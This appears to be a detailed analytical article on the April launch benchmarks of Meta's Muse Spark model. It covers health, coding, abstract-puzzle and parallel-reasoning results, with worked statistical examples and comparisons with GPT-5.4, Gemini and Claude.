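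Muse Spark trailed its three main rivals on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions. It answered between six and ten fewer questions correctly than each of them, and two more than Grok. Meta averaged four runs to reduce the effect of luck, but with so few questions, a score near 90% still has a standard error of about two points. No single one of these gaps is conclusive, even the 4.8-point gap with Gemini. Still, Muse Spark also finished behind the same three models on the Intelligence Index, and chance is unlikely to produce that order repeatedly.

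### HealthBench Hard

Muse Spark's most striking result was its 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. That was about twice Gemini's score and nearly three times Claude's.

Each prompt is a conversation that ends with a user's message, and the model writes the next reply. Some conversations require it to adapt its advice to local diseases and to the care available in the user's country. Others involve work for health professionals, such as writing clinical notes. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper that combines many medical benchmarks, a language model wrote most HealthBench conversations from lists of situations that doctors had drawn up. The rest came from doctors' attempts to provoke bad answers and from health questions that people often type into Google.

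Such a message has no single correct reply, so HealthBench uses a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, 262 in total, wrote the 48,562 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, clear communication, attention to the user's situation and whether the model follows instructions. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and a reply either meets it or doesn't.

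Suppose a user writes that her brother has had a fever since he came back from a region with malaria, and that the nearest hospital is three hours away. The doctors might award 10 points for advising a malaria test that day, 6 for asking about danger signs such as confusion, and 4 for suggesting where else he could get a test, for a maximum of 20. They might subtract 8 points for advice to wait a few days. A reply that recommends an immediate test and suggests a nearby clinic, but doesn't ask about danger signs, gets 14 points, or 70%. One that asks about danger signs and suggests the clinic, but advises waiting, gets 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 points, or 10%.

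In Meta's test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged which criteria each reply met. Muse Spark earned an average of 42.8% of the available points across all 1,000 conversations. A reply also loses points for leaving out something useful, so the score doesn't mean that 57% of the replies were wrong.

Muse Spark leads GPT-5.4 by only 2.7 points. If scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is a guess, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the lead would be suggestive but not conclusive. The leads of 22 points over Gemini and 28 over Claude are too large to be due to chance.

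Meta attributed the model's strength in health to training data, which it selected with more than 1,000 physicians to make the model's answers "more factual and comprehensive". This could plausibly have raised the HealthBench score a lot. A model that learns from replies doctors approve of will pick up habits such as asking for missing information and explaining when to seek urgent care, and the other doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria are likely to reward the same habits. But Meta published no comparison between versions of Muse Spark trained with and without this data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the lead the data explains.

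The results on MedXpertQA suggest that Muse Spark's advantage on HealthBench Hard came more from how it answers than from its medical knowledge. The image version of MedXpertQA has 2,000 questions about X-rays, tissue samples, skin conditions and other clinical pictures, each with five possible answers. Gemini got 81.3% right and Muse Spark 78.4%, so Gemini is unlikely to lack medical knowledge, yet it earned less than half as many points as Muse Spark on HealthBench Hard. Gemini may have given shorter answers, asked fewer questions, or left out warnings that the doctors wanted to see.

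The length of a reply could greatly affect its score, because a long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria and loses points for padding only if the doctors wrote a criterion against it. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta switched to HealthBench Pro, a later OpenAI test of 525 tasks that clinicians bring to AI. It reported a score corrected for answer length, as OpenAI does. The April scores had no such correction, so part of Muse Spark's lead over Gemini and Claude could reflect longer answers, but Meta didn't publish the lengths needed to check this.

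None of this shows how safe Muse Spark's medical advice was. An average can hide rare but serious mistakes. If ten of the 1,000 replies had contained a dangerous error that cut their scores from 50% to zero, the average would have fallen by only half a percentage point. A harmful statement that the doctors hadn't anticipated might not have lowered the score. The test also measures only the quality of a written reply. It involves no real patients, so it can't show whether people understand the advice, follow it or get better.

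Some of the health features Meta advertised were also quite different from the test. In one demonstration, a pescatarian with high cholesterol asks Muse Spark to mark recommended foods in a photo with green dots and the others in red, and to give each a health score out of ten. HealthBench's conversations are in text, so a good result is weak evidence that the model can identify the food in a photo or estimate its calories correctly.

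### How far independent tests support Meta's figures

On launch day, Kahn wrote that Muse Spark seemed to make Meta competitive again if independent experts could confirm the results. Artificial Analysis had already measured scores within about a point of Meta's on MMMU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Meta listed Gemini at 83.9% on MMMU-Pro, above the 82.4% Artificial Analysis reported, as one would expect if Meta's rule was to use each rival's better score.

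The two testers were further apart on Humanity's Last Exam, where Meta's score of 42.8% was 2.9 points higher than Artificial Analysis's. Meta used all 2,500 questions, while Artificial Analysis left out the 342 that involve images. Muse Spark's skill with images probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because for both scores to be right, it would have had to solve about 61% of the image questions, compared with 40% of the others. Differences in the instructions or the marking probably contributed too.

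The independent evidence covers only tests that Muse Spark didn't win. Artificial Analysis' launch results include no scores for CharXiv Reasoning, HealthBench Hard or DeepSearchQA, and few others could run these tests on Muse Spark without a public API. Meta's other figures are more believable because its scores on MMMU-Pro and GPQA Diamond agree with Artificial Analysis', but the 2.9-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam shows how far two testers can differ without either cheating. A difference that large would erase Muse Spark's lead on DeepSearchQA, its lead over GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Hard, and most of its lead over GPT-5.4 on CharXiv Reasoning. Its lead of more than 20 points over Gemini and Claude on HealthBench Hard would barely change.

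## Where did it trail, and what did Meta admit?

Meta admitted at launch that Muse Spark trailed its rivals at coding and at long tasks that require tools. The published results support this, although the gap was wide on some tests and small on others. In the same results, Muse Spark trailed by much more on abstract puzzles, which Meta didn't name as a weakness in either of its launch posts.

### What Meta and its executives said

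Meta made its plainest admission in the technical post, where it wrote that it was still investing in areas with "current performance gaps, such as long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". A long-horizon task has many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. "Coding workflows" probably means the whole job of changing a program, from finding the right files to testing the result.

The preceding sentence lists agentic tasks among Muse Spark's competitive areas, along with reasoning, health and image understanding. Both sentences can be true if the model did well on short tasks and worse on long ones.

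On launch day, Kahn quoted the admission with "specifically" where Meta's post has "such as". Either Meta edited the post afterwards or Kahn misquoted it. "Such as" allows for gaps beyond the two Meta named, which "specifically" would rule out.

The newsroom post, which far more people were likely to read, doesn't mention any gaps. It calls Muse Spark "an early data point on our trajectory", which several journalists took as an admission. In context, the phrase is more a promise about later models than an admission, because it comes right after a claim that Meta's models were "scaling predictably" and before a statement that larger ones were in development. The post also says that Muse Spark "excels at visual coding", meaning making small websites and games from a prompt. This doesn't contradict the technical post, because writing a small game from scratch is much easier than changing a large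 program that other people wrote. Still, someone who read only the newsroom post would have thought that coding was one of the model's strengths.

Meta's executives were franker with reporters. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that one executive said the model didn't set a new state of the art but could compete with the leading models at certain tasks, including image understanding and health. It adds that Meta acknowledged a gap in other areas, including coding. Axios paraphrased both statements rather than quoting them. They also cover only models that people could already use, which leaves out Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had described that same week. Anthropic considered Mythos so powerful that it gave only a handful of technology companies access at first.

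An unnamed executive also spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) is available in full only to subscribers, so many people probably learned of the remark from other outlets, whose summaries differ. Durán, in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team*, wrote that the model was not yet as capable as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini "in all areas". This could mean that it was worse at everything or only that it didn't match them at everything. Quartz (2026) supports the milder reading, since its summary of Bloomberg's report lists coding as a relative weakness and science, health and mathematics as strengths.

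The harshest version of Meta's admission appears in Tangermann's *First AI Model From Zuckerberg’s Wildly Expensive Superintelligence Lab Flops*. The photo caption says that Muse Spark can't keep up with its rivals "in some areas", but the article below it omits that qualifier, so readers would have thought Meta had conceded that the model trailed in every area. An executive is unlikely to have said that, because Meta's own results put Muse Spark ahead of all its rivals on health advice and chart questions.

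Alexandr Wang, the head of the new lab, made a vaguer concession. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first AI model from superintelligence team*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, quotes him as writing on social media that "there are certainly rough edges we will polish over time in model behavior". VentureBeat left out "in model behavior", which makes the remark sound like it is about the model's abilities. The full sentence could just as well be about its tone or conversational habits.

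Meta's later work fits the admission in the technical post better. Three months after the launch, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* described the next version as a model built for agentic tasks, with major gains in coding, tool use and computer use.

### Four coding tests

Muse Spark trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four coding benchmarks that Meta published, but the margins varied widely. The percentages below come from Meta's launch results and from AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores.

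| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Finish varied jobs at a command line | 59.0 | 68.5 | 9.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real bugs in existing programs | 77.4 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Solve programming contest problems | 80.0 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make harder changes to existing programs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 1.8 |

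Terminal-Bench 2.0 is related to the command-line test in the Intelligence Index, and each job runs on its own isolated computer. Meta gave Muse Spark only the command line as a tool and averaged the results of 15 attempts. The other rivals also scored higher than Muse Spark. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.1%, which is 16 points above Muse Spark.

SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source programs, such as the astronomy library Astropy. The model receives a report of the fault and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. It has to find the cause and edit the files, and the tester then runs a set of tests on the edited program. Muse Spark scored a little over three points below both Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and Gemini (80.6%). With 500 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 2.6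 points, so the gap may be partly luck.

Meta also repaired the tests for five of the 500 problems. Three had rejected the correct solution, and two needed internet access that Meta's system didn't provide. Google had already repaired the first three when it tested Gemini. The other two repairs could have given Muse Spark at most a 0.4-point advantage over Gemini.

SWE-Bench Pro works the same way but is harder. GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%, 5.3 points more than Muse Spark. On AI Stats' list, Muse Spark has the same score as GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4. It also trails M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, by almost four points, even though M2.7 ranked below it on the Intelligence Index. Meta called Muse Spark small, but these comparisons suggest that size alone doesn't explain its coding results.

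LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests. A typical problem is a puzzle about numbers or networks, and the model must write one C++ program that gives the right output for every hidden test. Meta used the problems from April to June 2025, the latest for which the full set of tests was available. It took Gemini's score on the same problems from the benchmark's own leaderboard. Both models came out long after those contests, so either could have been trained on the problems and their published solutions.

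### Why the gap was widest at the command line

Errors add up over a long job. Suppose that a job takes 30 steps and that the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. Then the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself 30 times:

0.9905³⁰ ≈ 75%

0.9826³⁰ ≈ 59%

These are roughly the scores of GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Under these assumptions, a difference of 0.8 percentage points in reliability at each step would produce the whole 16-point gap. The calculation is only an illustration, because real models can detect and fix their mistakes. But that is also a skill, and a model needs it less in a contest. A contest problem includes all the necessary information, and the model submits a single program without having to install anything or navigate an unfamiliar computer.

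Contest problems may also be easier to train on. Meta used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried many problems and training favoured whatever led to correct answers. Thousands of past contest problems exist, and software can mark an answer to each in seconds. Software can also mark command-line jobs, but each job needs its own prepared computer and takes much longer to run.

Fixing a bug in a large program also takes many steps, and Muse Spark was close to Gemini on both SWE-Bench tests, so the number of steps can't be the full explanation. One possible reason is that SWE-Bench problems all have the same form, so a model can learn a routine of reading the report, searching the code, making a change and running the tests. Command-line tasks vary much more.

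Part of the gap may also come from the scaffolds, since Muse Spark worked with a bare command line, while its rivals' published scores normally come from tools their developers chose. The scaffold can affect scores a good deal. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, checked its own set-up and found that GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, than in a scaffold with only a command line. Contest problems need hardly any scaffold, so this can't widen the gap there.

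A leaderboard run by Scale AI shows how much the order can change. Scale tests models on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro with standardized scaffolding. Wombatech (2026) reproduces the results as of 9 June:

| Model | Published at launch | Scale AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Muse Spark | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 46.1 |

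Muse Spark came second here, and Gemini fell from slightly ahead of it to nine points behind. Each of Scale's scores has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so the difference between two scores has a margin of about 5.1. Muse Spark's lead over Gemini is well outside that margin, but its lead over Claude and its deficit to GPT-5.4 are within it.

This evidence would be stronger if it came from a tester independent of Meta. Meta owns almost half of Scale AI, Wang's former company, though nothing suggests that Scale treated Muse Spark differently. Wombatech also mentions that some entries used a different scaffold, so the comparison may not be equally fair to every model.

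The evidence that Muse Spark trails in coding is much stronger for varied command-line work than for fixing bugs. Artificial Analysis ran its harder terminal test on all the models itself, and Muse Spark finished behind GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as Meta's figures would suggest. Meta was therefore right to admit a gap in coding.

### Office work and customer service

GDPval-AA, the office work test in the Intelligence Index, is closer to what most people would want from an agent. Muse Spark's Elo score was 1427, behind GPT-5.4 (1676) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1648) but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (1320). Artificial Analysis calculated these scores from a model judge's verdicts.

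On the 400-point scale used in chess, the gap between two scores gives the chance that the judge prefers one model's work:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The gap is the rival's score minus Muse Spark's. GPT-5.4 was 249 points ahead:

1 / (1 + 10^(249/400)) = 1 / (1 + 4.19) ≈ 19%

The judge would thus prefer Muse Spark's work in about 19 of 100 assignments and GPT-5.4's in the other 81. Gemini was 107 points behind, so the gap is negative:

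1 / (1 + 10^(−107/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 65%

These percentages hold only if GDPval-AA uses the chess scale, and Artificial Analysis didn't specify the scale in its launch post. On a scale twice as wide, Muse Spark would win 33% of contests against GPT-5.4 instead of 19%. The models would rank the same on any scale.

An Elo score also reflects only which result the judge preferred. Muse Spark's spreadsheet could be usable in many of the 81 assignments it would lose, or both models' spreadsheets could be wrong.

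Meta's own table gives Muse Spark 1444 points instead of 1427, probably because the two scores come from different days. VentureBeat also gives GPT-5.4 a different score, 1672, which is four points lower than in Artificial Analysis' post. Meta adding points to its own model's score wouldn't explain that difference. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with 1444 and 1672 the gap is 228 points and Muse Spark's chance of beating GPT-5.4 rises only from 19% to 21%.

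On office work, Muse Spark was in the middle of the group, well behind GPT-5.4 and Claude by either set of figures. More surprisingly, it beat Gemini, which shared first place on the Intelligence Index. Gemini was clearly better than Muse Spark at the command line, so skill at one kind of long task doesn't guarantee skill at another. Meta's phrase "long-horizon agentic systems" covers both kinds.

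The customer service results are weak evidence of a gap because the scores come from different sources. In τ²-Bench Telecom, where a model helps a simulated customer repair a phone connection, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark succeeded 91.5% of the time. LLM Stats, which collects scores from different testers, lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Taken at face value, these scores mean Muse Spark failed almost eight times as often as GPT-5.4 and twelve times as often as Claude, but a different set of instructions or a different simulated customer could easily account for a few points.

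### Abstract puzzles

Muse Spark's worst result against its main rivals was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. It scored 42.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 76.1%, according to VentureBeat.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple invented example, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell:

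```
1 1 0 0        3 3 0 0
1 1 0 2   →    3 3 0 0
0 0 0 2        0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

The square has survived, the other two shapes have disappeared, and the square has taken on colour 3. One rule that fits is "keep the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest". Now the model gets a new grid:

```
0 5 0 0
5 5 5 0   →    ?
0 5 0 4
6 0 0 4
```

The largest shape is the cross and the smallest is the single cell with colour 6, so the answer is a cross in colour 6 on an otherwise empty grid. A single pair can also fit other rules, such as "keep the shape in the top left corner", so a puzzle has several pairs. Real puzzles have larger grids and often combine two or three rules. The model gets no credit unless every cell is right.

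These puzzles require almost no knowledge of the world. They test whether a model can learn a new rule from a few examples, unlike the academic questions in most other reasoning tests.

Meta used the 120 public puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts was right, as in the benchmark's official competition. Muse Spark's 42.5% is 51 of the 120. By the same calculation as for ZeroBench, its single-attempt score would be between 24% and 42.5%.

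The rivals' scores may not come from the same test. A score of 76.5% would be 91.8 puzzles out of 120, and 76.1% would be 91.3. Neither is a whole number, so these scores can't be simple counts of solved puzzles like Muse Spark's. They could be averages over several runs, include partial credit for puzzles with more than one grid to fill in, or come from a different set of puzzles.

Another clue suggests that GPT-5.4's score came from Meta's own tests. LLM Stats lists the model at 73.3%, almost three points below the 76.1% Meta reported. Meta used the higher of the published score and its own result, so if OpenAI published 73.3%, the 76.1% probably comes from Meta's run, which would have used the public puzzles. Meta's methodology doesn't settle where either rival's score came from.

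The uncertainty makes little difference to the result. If the rivals' scores come from puzzles that the benchmark's organizers keep secret, the comparison favours Muse Spark, because only the public puzzles could easily have ended up in training data. With GPT-5.4's lower score of 73.3%, the gap would still be 31 points. On a test of 120 puzzles, the difference between two scores like these has a standard error of about six points, so luck can't explain a gap this large.

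The gap is also hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that Muse Spark was competitive at reasoning. Artificial Analysis had placed it third on Humanity's Last Exam, behind Gemini and GPT-5.4, and it had done fairly well on research-level physics. Muse Spark may have reasoned well when it could draw on knowledge of a subject and poorly when it had to find a rule from scratch. Or its rivals may have been trained more on such puzzles, in which case the gap would reflect training priorities more than general ability. The published scores fit both explanations. Muse Spark's skill with images may not have helped, since testers usually give language models the grids as rows of numbers.

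ARC-AGI-2 isn't one of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index, so this result didn't affect the score of 52. The Reuters report in Business Standard said that independent evaluations showed Muse Spark lagging in abstract reasoning as well as in coding. Meta had included the low score in its own results but listed only coding and long agentic tasks as "current performance gaps".

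## How much did longer and parallel reasoning add?

Nearly all the Muse Spark scores discussed so far come from Thinking mode, in which one agent works on each problem. Meta also tested Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on the same problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra agents raised Muse Spark's score from 42.8% to 50.2%, above the published scores of OpenAI's and Google's most powerful reasoning modes. Contemplating mode did less well on a physics olympiad, and it needed far more computation.

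### How Contemplating mode works

The simplest way to improve a reasoning model's answers is to let one agent think for longer. It writes out more steps, checks them and tries another approach if the first one fails. But the model produces its text in order, so three times as much reasoning takes about three times as long. A single agent can also misread the question at the start, and it may then spend the rest of its time building on the mistake.

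In Contemplating mode, several agents start separately. Meta names three stages: solution generation, iterative self-refinement and aggregation. Suppose that four agents have to count the ways of seating some guests around a table:

1. Each agent solves the problem. Two of them answer 12, one answers 24 and one answers 18.
2. Each agent goes over its solution, possibly several times. The agent that answered 24 notices that it counted every seating twice and changes its answer to 12. The agent that answered 18 finds no mistake.
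3. A final step combines the four solutions into one answer, in this case probably 12.

Meta scored only the final answer, so the extra agents didn't give Muse Spark extra chances, as they would under pass@k. Meta didn't explain how the last step chooses between solutions, or whether the agents read each other's work. A simple vote would work for the seating problem but fail on a problem that only one agent had solved.

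Choosing well matters a great deal. Users later saw 16 agents at work in Meta's app. If each of them had an independent 43% chance of solving any given question, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.57¹⁶ ≈ 99.99%

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was about seven points. The agents are copies of one model with the same gaps in their knowledge, so they probably all fail on many questions. On others, some agents may find the right answer, but the final step may pick a wrong one.

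### More computation in the same time

Meta claimed that several agents get better results than one agent thinking for longer, with "comparable latency" (a similar wait for the user). It supported the claim with a graph from its own tests.

The claim is plausible. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, studied a similar method six months before the launch. Most of them worked at Meta Superintelligence Labs, though Meta hasn't said that Contemplating mode uses their method. The model writes several drafts in parallel and condenses them into a short summary of where they agree, where they conflict and what remains open. It then starts the next round from that summary. In one example, the model writes eight drafts in the first round, four in the second and one in the last. If each draft takes 10,000 tokens, and we ignore the summaries, the totals are:

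tokens the user waits for: 3 × 10,000 = 30,000

tokens the company has to compute: (8 + 4 + 1) × 10,000 = 130,000

One agent writing 30,000 tokens would take about as long but need less than a quarter of the computation. In practice, the parallel method would be somewhat slower than this, because each round lasts until the slowest agent finishes.

Madaan and colleagues reported gains of 11% and 9% over a single long attempt taking the same amount of time on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Part of the advantage may come from starting fresh, since the researchers found that models tend to stay anchored to their earlier attempts.

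None of this makes parallel reasoning efficient. Meta's June safety report on the mode, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), says that it needs "substantially more inference-time compute". The report also found that on hard security challenges, repeated attempts by ordinary Muse Spark beat a similar parallel scaffold at every budget from $10 to $500. Repetition suits these challenges because it is usually obvious when an attempt has succeeded. Exam questions give no such signal, so the result may not carry over to them.

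### Five scores on one exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how much these choices matter. Muse Spark has at least five scores on it:

| Tester | Mode | Tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Thinking | No | 39.9 |
| Meta | Thinking | No | 42.8 |
| Meta | Contemplating | No | 50.2 |
| Meta | Thinking | Yes | 50.4 |
| Meta | Contemplating | Yes | 58.4 |

The 50.2% comes from Meta's launch results, as reproduced in Lushbinary's *Meta Muse Spark Developer Guide* (2026). The two scores with tools come from AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a list of published results. The tools were a command line and a web browser.

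Meta's launch post gave only the highest score, rounded to 58%, and didn't mention tools. *Life After Llama* compared this 58% with Artificial Analysis' 39.9%, as if Contemplating mode accounted for the whole difference of about 18 points. But Contemplating mode adds 7.4 points and the tools add 8.2. The other 2.9 points are the difference between the two testers' results for the same mode.

The 7.4-point gain amounts to 185 more correct answers out of 2,500. Muse Spark missed 1,430 questions in Thinking mode, so the extra agents reduced its misses by about an eighth.

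Tools alone added 7.6 points, slightly more than the extra agents did. Using both added 15.6 points, slightly more than the two gains combined. This suggests that the tools and extra agents mostly helped with different questions. For example, a browser can supply a fact that the model never learned, while having 16 agents can help catch a slip in a calculation.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini Deep Think

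Meta compared Contemplating mode with its rivals' most powerful modes, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. Parallel reasoning wasn't new, as Deep Think also uses it. TestingCatalog's *Meta started rolling out Contemplating mode for Meta AI* (2026) named xAI's Grok Heavy, which also has 16 agents, as the closest equivalent.

The next table gives each company's score for its standard model and then for its most powerful mode. The rivals' figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, and two lists of results, AI Stats and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

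| Standard model → most powerful mode | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark → Contemplating | 42.8 → 50.2 | 50.4 → 58.4 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4 Pro | 39.8 → 42.7 | 52.1 → 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Deep Think | 44.4 → 48.4 | 51.4 → 53.4 |

Contemplating mode scored highest without tools. Its 1.8-point lead over Deep Think could be luck, because the difference between two scores near 50% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro is too large to be luck, at more than six points even with the 43.9% that Meta's comparison gave GPT-5.4 Pro. That score is higher than the one OpenAI had published, presumably because Meta ran the model itself, got a better result and used the higher score.

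With tools, GPT-5.4 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, or about eight questions, which is effectively a tie. Deep Think was five points behind them. This comparison is less reliable because each company chose its own tools, and a better search engine could easily add a few points. The highest score AI Stats lists for that week is 64.7% with tools, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which few people could use.

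Muse Spark also gained more from its most powerful mode than either rival did from its own. Meta may have spent more computation per question or used a better scaffold. The standard model may also have had more room to improve, since it wrote about half as much in Thinking mode as GPT-5.4 did in Artificial Analysis' tests. The companies didn't publish how much computation their modes used on the exam, so it's hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

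The standard models' scores also depend on who tested them. By the companies' own figures, Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 by three points without tools. Artificial Analysis, which used only the questions without images, scored GPT-5.4 at 41.6%, higher than OpenAI had reported, and Muse Spark at 39.9%, lower than Meta had reported. A three-point gap between self-reported scores on this exam is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

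### Research tasks and olympiad physics

Meta also reported results on two much smaller science tests:

| Test | Contemplating (%) | GPT-5.4 Pro (%) | Deep Think (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience Research | 38.3 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 82.6 | 93.5 | 87.7 |

FrontierScience Research is an OpenAI benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks like those in scientific research. Experts wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each task, and a model grades answers against it. An answer counts as correct if it earns at least seven points.

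Meta averaged eight answers per task for Muse Spark but took only one from Deep Think, which it had to question through Google's website. Because Meta averaged the eight results instead of keeping the best, the extra answers didn't raise Muse Spark's expected score. Averaging eight answers from Deep Think would likewise have left its expected score unchanged, but its actual score would have depended less on luck.

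Deep Think's 23.3% is 14 tasks out of 60. With one answer per task, a score like that has a standard error of up to 5.5 points. Muse Spark answered each task eight times, which cut the error from luck in individual answers to about a third. The gap of 15 points, or nine tasks, is probably too large to be luck alone, but it is much less certain than it looks in the table. Deep Think's website may also add instructions or limits that lowered its score.

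Muse Spark led GPT-5.4 Pro by 1.6 points, or one task, so the two were effectively level. OpenAI itself published GPT-5.4 Pro's 36.7%, along with 33.0% for the standard GPT-5.4. Meta said it used the same judge and judging instructions as the outside evaluation, which makes this comparison fairer than most comparisons of two companies' figures.

The physics test consists of the three theory problems from the 2025 olympiad. Muse Spark answered each one three times, and human graders marked the solutions by the competition's guidelines without knowing whose they were. Subject experts then checked the marks. The problems are worth 30 marks in total, so Muse Spark earned about 24.8 on average, Deep Think 26.3 and GPT-5.4 Pro 28.1.

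Human marking is a strength here because graders can give credit for a sound derivation that ends in a wrong number. But there were only three problems, and one part of one problem could account for the 1.5 marks by which Muse Spark trailed Deep Think. Repeated attempts at the same problems show only how consistent a model is on them. Deep Think's score also came from Google, whose graders may have been stricter or more generous than Meta's.

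The result shows that Contemplating mode didn't lead on all of the few tests Meta chose for it. Google DeepMind listed 76.3% for the older Gemini 3 Pro and 71.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, both in their ordinary thinking modes. Muse Spark beat those scores, but it had more agents working on the problems.

Meta didn't list a Contemplating run on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test on which Muse Spark had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 34 points. Deep Think scored 84.6% on the test, about eight points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar gain from Contemplating would still have left Muse Spark far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

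### When people could try it

Meta's technical post announced the release of Contemplating mode but said it would reach meta.ai gradually.

The first users had the mode within days. On 12 April one of them, Paul Couvert, posted that it ran 16 agents on a prompt and combined their answers. Two days later TestingCatalog reported that a button for the mode had begun to appear in the Meta AI app. The mode was free, whereas Grok Heavy required a subscription of about $30 a month and OpenAI limited GPT-5.4 Pro in ChatGPT to its Pro and Enterprise plans.

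Anyone who read about the 58% on 8 April therefore probably couldn't yet use the mode that produced it. Even people with early access could try only a few of the exam's 2,500 questions by hand, and Artificial Analysis had tested only Thinking mode. The Contemplating scores thus depended more on Meta's own reporting than the Thinking scores did.

### Training the model to think less

While Contemplating mode spends more computation on a problem, Meta had trained the underlying model to spend less. During reinforcement learning it rewarded correct answers but subtracted a penalty for thinking time. Meta didn't publish the formula, but a simple version shows the effect. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 0.01. The average reward for two ways of working might then be:

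| Problem | 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% correct: 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 | 80% correct: 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Hard | 20% correct: 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 60% correct: 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |

With the token penalty, the short solution gets the higher reward on the easy problem, even though it is right less often, and the longer solution gets the higher reward on the hard one. Training with such a penalty pushes a model to use more tokens only on problems that need them. If the penalty is too high, the model uses fewer tokens but becomes less accurate.

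Meta described three phases of training on AIME and some other tests. Muse Spark first improved by thinking for longer. Its solutions then became much shorter, which Meta called "thought compression" and attributed to the penalty. Finally, they grew longer again and results improved further. The order makes sense because a model has to find solutions before it can learn to shorten them. To confirm that the penalty caused the shortening, Meta would need to compare this training run with one that had no penalty, and its post doesn't describe such a comparison.

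### What the token counts show about cost

Artificial Analysis counted the output tokens, including reasoning, that each model produced on the Intelligence Index:

| Model | Output tokens (millions) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 57 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 | 53 |

Muse Spark used less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and little more than a third as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only one point higher. Artificial Analysis called Muse Spark "notably token efficient for its intelligence level". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored five points more than Muse Spark with about the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4 and Claude were tested at their top reasoning settings, where the last few points tend to take many extra tokens. At lower settings, both models would have used fewer tokens and probably scored somewhat lower.

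Turning tokens into money requires a price, and Meta hadn't published one. OpenAI charged $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, so its output on the index would cost:

120 × $15 = $1,800

If priced below about $31 per million, Muse Spark's 58 million output tokens would cost less than GPT-5.4's. But this leaves out input tokens, which customers also pay for. These can add up on agentic tasks, because the model has to process the earlier steps again each time it takes a new one.

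Token counts are also a poor guide to what Muse Spark cost Meta to run. A large model needs more computation per token than a small one, and Meta had called Muse Spark small without publishing its size. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so 58 million tokens from one model may hold more text than 58 million from another. Meta did not sell access to its models until Muse Spark 1.1, three months later, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

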